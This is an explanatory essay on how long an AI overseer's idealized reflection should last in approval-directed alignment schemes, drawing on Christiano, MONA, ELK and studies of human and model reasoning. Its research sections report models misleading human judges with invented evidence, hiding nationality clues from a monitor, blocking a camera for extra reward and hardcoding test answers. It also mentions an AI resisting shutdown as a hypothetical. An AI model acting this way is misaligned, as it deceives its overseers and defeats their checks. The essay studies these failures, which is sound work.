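# How long an AI overseer's idealized deliberation should last, and what should end it

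## What is an idealized overseer, and why does its thinking time matter?

An idealized overseer is an imagined version of a real person who thinks about a question under better conditions, with more time, fuller information and perhaps some assistants and computers. Moral philosophers have long asked what such a figure would want, as a way of saying what is good for the real person. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, have put the idea to a more practical use. People's quick answers are often wrong, and nobody has written a full list of what people care about. So some researchers would have an AI system act on the answer its user would reach after thinking the matter over. The system has to work out what that answer would be, and the user may never do the thinking.

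Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means defining what is good by describing a process for finding it out, instead of listing what is good. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI that takes its values from what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had more time to think. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to write such a goal down precisely. He claimed the result was the first precise specification he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate answer to the problem of controlling AI.

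### Arthur, Hugh and "at length"

Two years later, Christiano made a more modest proposal in *Approval directed agents*, an essay carried on the reference site Arbital. In it, an AI agent called Arthur estimates the rating a human called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this behaviour approval-directed and calls Hugh the overseer, the person whose approval, real or imagined, determines what the AI should do.

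A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes whatever actions best bring about some outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would rate highly and passes over a winning move if Hugh would never see the point of it. Christiano accepts this limitation. He writes that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because an action has to look good to both of them.

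Much of Christiano's explanation of why Hugh would want Arthur, other than to save himself work, concerns time. Hugh takes part only in a hypothetical rating process, so he can hypothetically spend far longer on each decision than would ever be practical. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second, an imagined Hugh can ponder each one, and the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh is in real life. Longer thought raises Hugh's side of the minimum, and so the quality of what Arthur does.

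The definition does not specify how long "at length" is. When Christiano sketches how one might put the question to a system that understands ordinary language, he gives Hugh "a few hours", but elsewhere in the essay he lists "very long time periods" among the resources Hugh could draw on. A minute seems too short, but an afternoon and a century both fit the wording, and an Arthur built around an afternoon of thought may behave quite differently from one built around a century.

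In *Indirect decision theory*, a companion essay also on Arbital, Christiano defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The AI then takes the action with the highest expected value, E[U′(a)]. If T is how long the reflection lasts, the quantity should really be U′(a, T), and the best action may not be the same for every T. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar variable explicit. It assesses a course of events by whether the person would still endorse it given their preferences at a later time T, and describes the result as "horizon-relative". Its T is a date in the person's actual life, when events as well as thought have changed them, rather than the length of an imagined deliberation, but in both cases the judgment depends on T.

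### Defining a deliberation and running one

The overseer's thinking time is separate from the AI's running time. The idealized deliberation defines which answer counts as right, and the AI estimates that answer by whatever quicker means it has, much as engineers estimate how a dam will look after a century without waiting a century. A definition that specifies fifty years of thought can therefore still be useful to an assistant that needs an answer by Friday.

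*Implementing our considered judgment*, another of Christiano's Arbital essays, separates "The ideal" from "The implementation". In the ideal, a person spends a few days on a question, with some unusual help that a later section describes. The implementation is a prediction program with a log of past questions and answers. For 99 in 100 new questions, the program predicts, in a single call, what the person would have answered after those days of thought. In the remaining case, a real person also spends a few days on a sample question and adds the answer to the log, which keeps the predictions accurate.

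This arrangement is close to unavoidable, as Steven Byrnes argues in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). The post tries to keep the approval idea without Christiano's methods for building it, which Byrnes doubts would work well. He estimates that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. An AI doing useful work would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than hired humans could supply, and humans couldn't read most of the plans anyway. So a learned substitute for Hugh has to rate them. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute and the real Hugh disagree, but he doesn't claim to know.

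Long imagined deliberation makes that worry worse. Christiano's log works because somebody can spend a few days on a sample question, which gives the predictor real answers to learn from. Nobody can supply answers that took fifty years of thought, so a system meant to predict them would have to learn from people who thought for hours or weeks, and its designers would have to hope that the pattern carried over. Imagining a longer deliberation adds no running time, but it leaves the designers unable to check the predictions against a real case.

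Some recent methods use a real overseer during training. *MONA* (2025) describes one such method, meant to stop AI systems from learning multi-step tricks that earn reward without doing the task. The overseer approves or disapproves of each step, and the system's foresight has to come from that approval because the method does not optimize over the long-run outcome. In one variant, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves from that point and rates the step by whether it helps. An overseer who spends ten seconds on each step will probably look less far ahead than one who spends an hour, and nothing else in the training compensates for that.

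The way Hugh assigns ratings also matters, because Arthur only estimates Hugh's verdict. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects that Hugh will know for certain whether it holds when he gives the rating. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the risk. Christiano would have Hugh mark down actions that were risky given what Arthur could know, or give a collapse a terrible rating and excess caution only a small penalty, and probably both. Longer deliberation makes the problem worse, because the more the imagined Hugh learns that Arthur doesn't know, the more often Arthur faces choices like this one.

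### A ten-year lease

Suppose Hugh lets an AI, Arthur, make his housing decisions. A landlord offers a flat on a ten-year lease, and Arthur must sign or decline by tomorrow evening. Arthur will do whatever Hugh would approve of on reflection, so Arthur's designers have to choose how much reflection to assume.

After one minute, Hugh has noticed that the rent is low and the location is ten minutes from his office. He approves, and Arthur signs.

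After a day, Hugh has read the contract and found that he can't leave before the seventh year and that the tenant pays for the roof. These facts change his verdict without changing what he cares about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar example in *On the limits of idealized values*, in which a man wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot without feelings. A day also gives Hugh time to think through arguments. He recalls that he turned down a good job last year because it would have tied him to the city for five years, and he can't easily hold to that reason and also take the lease. He decides that he meant what he said about the job, so Arthur declines.

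If the imagined Hugh has fifty years to think, the question is still whether to sign tomorrow's lease, and the flat, the landlord and the real Hugh are unchanged. The imagined Hugh presumably ran out of facts about the flat in the first few weeks and out of new arguments about leases soon after. From then on, only Hugh himself can change. He may come to believe that where he lives hardly matters, that comfort is a distraction, and that he should take the cheapest rent on offer and give the rest of his money away, in which case he approves and Arthur signs after all. The action is the same as after one minute of thought, but the real Hugh, who has to live in the flat, might find the reasons baffling.

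Carlsmith's essay shows how hard it is to tell whether that last verdict is wiser than the one-day verdict. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He is inclined to call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would think he had seen something true. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value to settle the matter. A later section covers drift, which is change of this kind that the person served would not accept as an improvement. For the lease, it's enough that a long deliberation can replace the values the AI was supposed to serve, and that a one-day deliberation is much less likely to do so.

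### Time per step, total thought and the stopping rule

"Fifty years of thought" could mean one Hugh thinking for fifty years, or about 18,000 copies of Hugh who each think for one day and pass notes to one another. One copy might read the repair clause, another might look into what roofs cost, and another might think about whether Hugh wants to live nearer his mother. Time per step is how long any one copy thinks before answering, and total thought is the thinking time of all the copies added together. The lone Hugh has fifty years of both. The copies have the same total thought but a time per step of one day, so none of them has fifty years in which to change into a different person. Christiano's scheme HCH, an imagined tree of copies who consult further copies, depends on separating time per step from total thought.

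A proposal must also say what ends the thinking. Under a fixed budget, the overseer stops after a set time. If Hugh gets one day, he must stop even if the landlord's office, which could have answered his last question, opens the next morning. In self-ended deliberation, the overseer thinks until he declares himself finished. That suits a careful Hugh, but a bored Hugh might stop after ten minutes, and if Hugh has changed along the way, the changed Hugh decides whether he has changed enough. A convergence test ends the deliberation once further thought is expected to leave the answer unchanged. Christiano's formal idea of considered judgment is related. It describes a state in which another round of reflection changes none of the person's answers. For the lease, a convergence test might well end the deliberation on day three, when the facts are in and Hugh's mind seems made up, and so never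 reach the year in which he would have reopened the question.

Any specific length of deliberation is open to the complaint that it is arbitrary. Carlsmith considers a standard on which what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with each step of their reasoning checked by another ten copies who had a thousand years to think about that step. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and compares the choice to a game of naming the largest number. But he is objecting only to the idea that an imagined deliberation makes things valuable for a person. He says the difficulty doesn't apply to processes one could actually run, or to the search for a process that is merely better than deferring to one's present self. Arthur's designers could settle for this lower standard. They can say that Hugh is a better guide after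 reading the contract than after glancing at the rent, without knowing how long he should ideally deliberate.

### Does approval-direction avoid the problem of defining reflection?

Christiano argues that approval-direction is easier to define than a goal and more forgiving of mistakes. He calls its commitments "extremely minimal" because people need not decide in advance what they want in a situation that may never arise. Sceptics object that the difficulty remains, because a designer who avoids defining Hugh's values has to define his reflection instead. Arthur still has to learn, or his designers have to specify, what considering something at length means, and he also needs a model of the present Hugh for the reflection to start from. Whether Arthur signs the lease could depend on whether the imagined Hugh is rested, may ring his sister, or knows that he is imaginary.

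One defence is that nobody has to define anything, because Arthur can learn from examples. People rate some actions after thinking about them, and a predictor learns to imitate the ratings. Defenders add that errors in such a predictor do less harm than errors in a goal. In Christiano's example, Hugh is so apathetic that he rates everything superficially. An Arthur who follows him would be lackadaisical, and Hugh would soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against him and hide it. This is a good argument about the harm mistakes do, but it falls short as an answer to the objection, because the raters still thought for some length of time. Ratings made in a minute teach Arthur to predict a one-minute Hugh, whether or not the people collecting them meant to choose a minute.

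Christiano also expects the overseer to improve as the system runs. An approval-directed agent can change its own overseer if the current overseer approves, so designers could begin with a simple Hugh and let him authorize a Hugh who thinks for longer. This takes much of the burden off the designers, but the first Hugh still needs some amount of time to consider whether longer is better, and his answer may depend on how much he gets. A later Hugh's satisfaction with the process doesn't prove much either, because, as Carlsmith points out, people who come out of almost any process with new values tend to endorse the process that gave them those values. Somebody therefore has to choose the first overseer's thinking time on other grounds, and Christiano leaned towards a short one, the few hours of his natural-language example.

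## Why might a few hours of thought be enough?

Christiano preferred a few hours mainly because he worried about what a longer deliberation would do to the person deliberating. In his 2014 essay on Arbital, he writes that what he would say after thinking for a very long time might be surprising. He might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. He worries much less about what he would say after a few hours, because that is "close enough to real life" that he wouldn't expect his values or beliefs to stray far. Short deliberations are also easier to predict, and they leave less time for unexpected lines of thought.

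He suggests fixing the surroundings too, so that the imagined hours take place at his own desk "under completely normal conditions". If Hugh were in a blank room with no memory of arriving, he might spend the time wondering where he was instead of thinking about the question. The real Hugh has also spent hundreds of ordinary afternoons at his desk, and an AI could have records of what he decided on them.

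These are reasons to think a short window is safe, but they also imply that five minutes would be safer still. Christiano also needs a reason to think an afternoon is long enough for Hugh to judge well, and he bases it on what Hugh has to judge.

### Judging an action instead of a future

About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compared two ways of using a person's reflection to guide an AI. In one, the person reflects on how good each possible future would be, and the AI tries to bring about the best one. That future may span billions of years and include worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. An afternoon would be far too short for Hugh to evaluate it, because he would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become a radically different and wiser person, and settle what kind of society he wants to live in.

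In the other, the person reflects on how good an action would be. Christiano argues that Hugh then needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". For the ten-year lease, Hugh needs to know the rent, the repair clause and whatever else Arthur has found out, and to judge from these facts which choice is better. He doesn't have to decide what a good life would look like in the tenth year.

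Christiano illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. With enough reflection, Hugh could learn which one. Suppose Arthur has to choose a box now, and a faint rattle from box A makes Arthur 70% confident that the diamond is there (the number is only illustrative).

If the imagined Hugh has a month and any instruments he likes, he will find out where the diamond is, rate that box 1 and rate the other 0. Arthur doesn't know what Hugh would find, so he expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and takes A. If Hugh instead has only an afternoon and the same rattle, he also thinks A more likely and rates it higher, so Arthur again takes A. If the diamond is in B, Arthur misses it in both cases. The extra weeks of imagined investigation can't help him, because he doesn't know what they would turn up.

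If Hugh knows only what Arthur knows, he also avoids the bridge problem from the previous section. He would see the same 1% chance of collapse that Arthur sees, and could rate the crossing as a bad risk.

As Christiano notes, the argument requires Hugh to think for at least as long as the AI does and to use at least as much evidence. If Arthur heard the rattle and Hugh didn't, Hugh might prefer B because it is nearer the door, and Arthur would take B despite having evidence for A. So the length needed depends on the agent. An afternoon may be plenty if Arthur has read one lease, but far too little if he has read every court case about roof repairs.

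More time won't always close the gap, either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI model that predicts what cameras will show, including under plans that tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The model may contain information about the tampering that people can't get from the predicted pictures. Hugh would still lack that information after studying the pictures for ten years. The paper treats getting it out of the model as an open problem.

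The box example also assumes that Hugh already wants the diamond and that longer reflection only uncovers a fact Arthur can't get at. If a month of thought would predictably persuade Hugh that diamonds are worthless, and Arthur could foresee this, Arthur would choose differently depending on whether Hugh's deliberation lasted a month or an afternoon. So the example shows that a short window loses nothing when more time would only reveal facts the AI can't get at. It leaves open whether Hugh should want Arthur to follow Hugh's values after an afternoon of thought or after a month. On that question, Christiano relies on his earlier point that the afternoon stays closer to real life.

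An overseer can reach some of the most important verdicts almost immediately. Christiano discusses an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn more about what the user wants. He notes that it takes no great intelligence to see that the user won't approve. The same goes for an AI that considers running on after its user has told it to shut down. If the worst actions are mostly this easy to recognize, an overseer who thinks for only an afternoon will block them, even if he often misjudges harder questions, such as those about a lease.

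### Starting with a modest overseer

The limit of a few hours could rise over time, because Christiano would strengthen the overseer gradually, along with the agent. Hugh might spend ten minutes judging how an early version of Arthur sorts his post. By the time Arthur negotiates leases, Hugh might have an afternoon and some assistants. Arthur can help strengthen the overseer by advising Hugh on how to define a better one, advising him while he rates, or acting as overseer for a more powerful successor. Christiano thinks gradual change is much easier than a single jump, because small changes are more predictable and people can make each one with better assistants than they had for the last.

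He expects this process to eventually produce the overseer we would have wanted from the start, provided that the early overseers approve of scaling up and can recognize improvements. I think the second condition is harder to meet, and it gets harder as the changes get stranger. Hugh can tell that he judges better when rested than when tired, but he may have no idea whether forty years of philosophy would improve his judgment.

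Starting with little deliberation is tolerable only if a weak overseer's mistakes do little harm. Christiano claims, as the previous section noted, that if Hugh rates superficially, Arthur will be lackadaisical rather than hostile. Rohin Shah makes a similar point in the comments on a post he wrote with Farquhar and Lindner about MONA, the training method that rewards an agent for an overseer's approval of each step. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer can see what happened and will approve going back and then clicking "Book". Shah expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still get the table.

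Some overseers are inattentive. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get too many permission requests approve them by reflex. This becomes a problem when training rewards an agent for whatever such people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on rewards designed to imitate human judgment, then asked people to check the models' work. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a computer program. After training, the judges approved more of the work, though it was barely more often correct. In one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and for programs it rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or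 invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests the judges tended to try.

Those models were neither hostile nor lackadaisical, but their mistakes had become harder to notice, which undermines Christiano's expectation that Hugh would soon spot the problem. The experiment is weaker evidence about short windows than it first appears, because the training never used the timed ratings. The reward for programs was passing the two simplest tests, and the reward in the passage task above came from a model that imitated judges who had no time limit. So hurried judges alone can't explain the result.

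Christiano warned in 2014 that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might seek out actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He proposed that Hugh's approval also govern the agent's internal steps, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. Wen and colleagues rewarded only finished answers, so their models had no such check.

### The agent's horizon and the overseer's hours

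MONA is the closest recent work to Christiano's proposal. It shows how easy it is to confuse how far ahead training pushes the agent to plan with how long the overseer thinks before approving a step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. At the first step of a task, the agent learns to maximize r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on to the end, where each r is the reward at one step, so it can learn to give up reward now to set up a trick later. Under MONA, it learns to maximize only r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the first action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent's one-step horizon doesn't limit how long the overseer can think about A₁, and Farquhar and colleagues allow for thousands of person-hours of research into the consequences of a single action.

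One experiment in *MONA* used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly, which it could only do by hiding clues to nationality in the wording of the rewritten text. With MONA and the same feedback, it scored about 70%, the best possible without those clues.

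The overseer's quality still mattered. In a toy grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. However, when the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. So a hurried overseer may tempt designers to let the agent plan further ahead, which made cheating more likely in this experiment.

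Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in this grid world with simple learned predictors of good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. That looks like Christiano's lackadaisical agent. But Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and he notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of training for long tasks, describes a more harmful failure, in which models trained to score individual steps tend to reward plausible-looking steps over correct ones unless something such as a search through possible continuations grounds the scores.

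### What Hugh can't learn in an afternoon

If Arthur wants to know whether the concrete in the roof is sound, Hugh can't learn structural engineering by the evening, but he can approve calling an engineer. Often a short deliberation doesn't need to produce more than that. Moral questions are harder to hand over. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to support a rule that would bind Hugh's descendants for centuries. The right choice depends almost entirely on how good those centuries would be, so Hugh has to judge that future to judge the action. He could tell Arthur to wait, but if waiting isn't possible, he has to give a verdict on something he has barely begun to understand.

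Even on familiar questions, Hugh's judgment limits Arthur's. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* concedes that its method would struggle to produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. The paper accepts this limitation for future systems whose rewards people can't trust, and doesn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025.

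They also suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In an afternoon, Hugh may be unable to judge a year-long property deal but able to judge the next letter to the landlord. The agent can still cheat within a small step. In a coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. A small step, such as signing a ten-year lease, can also have large consequences.

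### Help for the overseer

The usual reply to these limits is that Hugh can have help. Christiano gives the imagined Hugh computers and assistants, and a later section covers assistants who are copies of Hugh. A real Hugh who has to supply training examples also needs help, because spending three hours on each of an agent's 500 actions would take him about nine months of full-time work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in long chains, and recommends AI-assisted oversight along with human decisions at points selected by risk and reversibility. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, develop training methods for subjects where experts can judge outputs well but have time for only a few.

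How much AI help improves a person's judgment depends on its form. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters' combined votes were right 71.3% of the time, and the checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. When the assistant also displayed its own verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made their judgments worse.

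*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking court default judgments (rulings made when one side doesn't respond) also became more accurate with an AI assistant, largely by following its correct recommendations. This helps when the recommendations are correct, but an overseer who mostly follows an AI assistant has in effect handed it the job of overseeing.

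Giving the overseer a stronger helper can bring back the problem that approval was meant to solve. *MONA* describes an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan application will turn out. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and predict a good result without explaining why, and the overseer would reward the cheating without understanding it. When the researchers based approval on a simulated loan decision by a second, fixed model, the hidden clues did return.

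In Christiano's version, a real overseer gets help by talking with existing AI systems for perhaps a week. In the later Arbital essay, he calls it "a big open question" whether this would inform the overseer well enough to judge what the AI proposes.

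## What happens to people's judgments when they get more time?

Letting an overseer deliberate for an afternoon instead of a minute is better only if people judge better after an afternoon. Researchers have tested this idea over shorter periods by giving people anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes to answer the same question. More time made factual judgments somewhat more accurate, but its effects on moral judgments were much less consistent, and it did not reduce some well-known biases.

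### Facts and estimates

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) argued that building an AI to decide as a person would is only promising if the AI imitates people's slow judgments, which are expensive to collect. One slow judgment could take five hours of work, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a web page by Ought, a research group that took part in the project. The team wanted to know whether cheap, quick judgments could help predict the slow ones.

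Researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people estimated how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They couldn't look anything up, and they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to change it, and then another 180. In the other task, they estimated how likely it was that a claim by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web, and the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

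Many people began at 50% and grew more confident, in one direction or the other, with more time. Those who were confident from the start seldom changed their answers. Slow judgments were significantly more accurate than fast ones, but the gap was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. They published a chart of people's errors at the fast and slow speeds, but not the average error at each speed.

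Their other results show how accurate people were by the end. The measure is the squared gap between a person's probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all the answers. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. As a benchmark for their prediction programs, the researchers included one that knew the truth and predicted that everyone would state it with full confidence. That program's error equals the people's own error, which was 0.216 for the estimates and 0.242 for the political claims. So with up to eight minutes and a search engine, people judging political claims did barely better than if they had always answered 50%.

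Overconfidence accounts for much of this. The slow estimates' average squared distance from 50% was 0.138. If people's confidence had matched their accuracy, their error would have been 0.25 minus 0.138, or about 0.11, which is roughly half their actual error. Extra time made people surer, and by the end they were much too sure. An AI that follows Hugh's ratings would take on that overconfidence.

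The small gain from extra time may reflect the tasks more than the value of thinking longer. People were free to stop early, and someone who doesn't know what a blue whale weighs may not make a better guess four minutes later. They had also just given a quick answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more research and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. Hugh's lease is an example, because an hour spent reading the contract turns up the repair clause.

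### Predicting slow answers from fast ones

The designers of an approval-directed agent want to know whether a program can learn people's slow answers mostly from their fast ones. Evans and colleagues tested this by hiding most of the slow answers from their programs during training. In the hardest version, the programs saw slow answers for only about 3% of person-question pairs. The error of one of the two best programs rose from 0.098 to 0.114 on the estimates and from 0.123 to 0.127 on the political claims. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138 on the estimates and 0.137 on the political claims.

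So the program lost fairly little when it had to learn from fast answers. But it ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It pooled other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't predict answers to a question that nobody had answered yet, such as the one about Hugh's lease. The researchers concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good testing ground. Their programs also date from 2018, and today's language models could get far more out of the wording. Even a very good result would only show that 15-second answers help to predict answers given about four minutes later, which is a much smaller step than the one from days to decades.

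### Does reflection change moral verdicts?

Most experiments on moral judgment and time use some form of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject the push. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this by saying that quick, effortless reactions tend to oppose harming someone, while slow, deliberate thinking tends to favour saving the greater number. If he is right, a longer deliberation would push Hugh's moral verdicts towards saving more people.

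Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants in which experimenters tried to encourage or hinder deliberate thinking, for example by setting a deadline, enforcing a delay, telling people to think carefully or making them memorize something at the same time. On average, more deliberation moved people towards saving the greater number by 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny and just short of statistical significance. Small studies with contrary results seemed to be missing from the published record. When Rehren corrected for this, the effect vanished or turned slightly negative, depending on the correction method.

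The results varied far more than chance would explain, so an average near zero may hide effects that run in opposite directions. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) compared time pressure with an enforced delay in about 1,100 people and found no evidence that time pressure changed their moral judgments. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) found that the share of 119 Japanese women students who favoured saving the greater number fell from 52.9% when they judged intuitively to 43.7% after deliberating and 37.0% after a group discussion.

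Other experimenters ask each person twice. Bago and De Neys (2019) had people judge a dilemma under time pressure while doing a distracting task, then judge it again with no time limit or distraction. The course notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* report that people sometimes corrected themselves on reflection, but that these cases were "the exception rather than the rule". The large majority of those who ended up favouring the greater number had favoured it from the start. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used the same design in seven studies of economic games, where people choose between a selfish and a generous option. They concluded that we must rethink the idea that people need deliberation to correct their first impulse.

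The two-answer design has the same weakness as the estimation study, since people may stand by an answer they have just given. According to the course notes, the results also conflict with those of Gawronski and colleagues (2017), who found that a distracting task makes people more inclined to do nothing. If so, people's first answers in Bago and De Neys's study should have tended against intervening, but apparently they didn't.

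These results give some support for letting Hugh deliberate for only a few hours. If his moral verdicts hardly change between ten seconds and two minutes, they may be stable, and the exact length of a short window may not matter much. But it is just as possible that nobody does any serious moral thinking in two minutes. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because none of them gave people as long as an afternoon.

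### Time to weigh an argument

Time may matter more when people have something to think about. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012. Participants read a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, which most people condemn and find hard to reason about, together with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some participants had to answer at once and others had extra time to reflect. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had extra time. If that held in general, it would be a good reason to give an overseer more time, because time would help people tell good arguments from bad ones.

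Two later replications did not find that extra time made people more responsive to the strength of an argument. The original experiment had 142 participants, according to Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, a Czech report on the attempt to repeat it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes the replications, which had 347 and 717 Czech students. The researchers registered their plans in advance and gave the reflecting groups two minutes to think. In the larger replication, the strong argument had a very small effect with or without the extra time. The original effect may not exist, or it may appear only in some populations or settings.

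How people use their time may matter more than how much of it they have. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which some participants were told to think about the reasons for their choice. In some but not all of the experiments, those participants became more sensitive to moral rules. The time they spent didn't consistently account for the change. A designer who fixes only the length of Hugh's deliberation therefore leaves out what Hugh thinks about during it, which may affect the verdict more.

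### Philosophers and the trolley

Philosophers are a good test of whether practice at careful thinking protects people from bias. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This group did take longer, with a median time of 98 seconds on the first puzzle, compared with 49 seconds in the other group.

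One test was whether the order of the puzzles changed people's judgments. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The order moved the average rating for diverting the trolley from mildly good to mildly bad. It was 3.2 among people who saw that case first and 4.2 among people who had just judged a case where the agent pushes or drops someone into the trolley's path.

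The other test varied the wording of a choice between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of people saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When the same outcomes were described in terms of deaths, 79% chose it. The figures for the non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

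Philosophers were about as susceptible to both effects as everyone else, even when they claimed expertise on these puzzles. The effects were about the same size in the reflecting group as in the other group, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, but still suspected that the biases would shrink at some level of expertise.

Reflection changed people's verdicts but did not make them less vulnerable to order and wording. In the reflecting group, 39% gave both trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% in the other group, so more thought led more people to distinguish between the cases.

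This is a practical problem for an approval-directed agent. Arthur has to describe the lease to Hugh, and he could list either what Hugh would gain by signing or what he would lose by declining. On this evidence, giving Hugh twice as much time wouldn't stop the wording from affecting his judgment. Showing him both descriptions might help, since people who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split the second time. But 98 seconds is much shorter than an afternoon, and Hugh might notice over several hours what he misses in two minutes.

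### Language models that reason for longer

Experimenters can vary a language model's thinking time much more easily than a person's. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user can ask for more or less of it, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer reasoning generally improves the answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the answers worse.

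In the simplest task, the researchers told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant remarks about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant remarks, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 held up better, and when the distractions were snippets of computer code, its accuracy rose as the researchers asked for more reasoning. When models failed, their written reasoning often reached the simple answer partway through, then returned to the distractions and abandoned it.

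In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, of which hours of study are by far the best predictor. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict grades poorly. Showing it eight or sixteen other students with their actual grades largely corrected this. A judge who thinks longer without new information can reach a plausible but wrong conclusion, and a few real cases for comparison may help more than another hour of thought.

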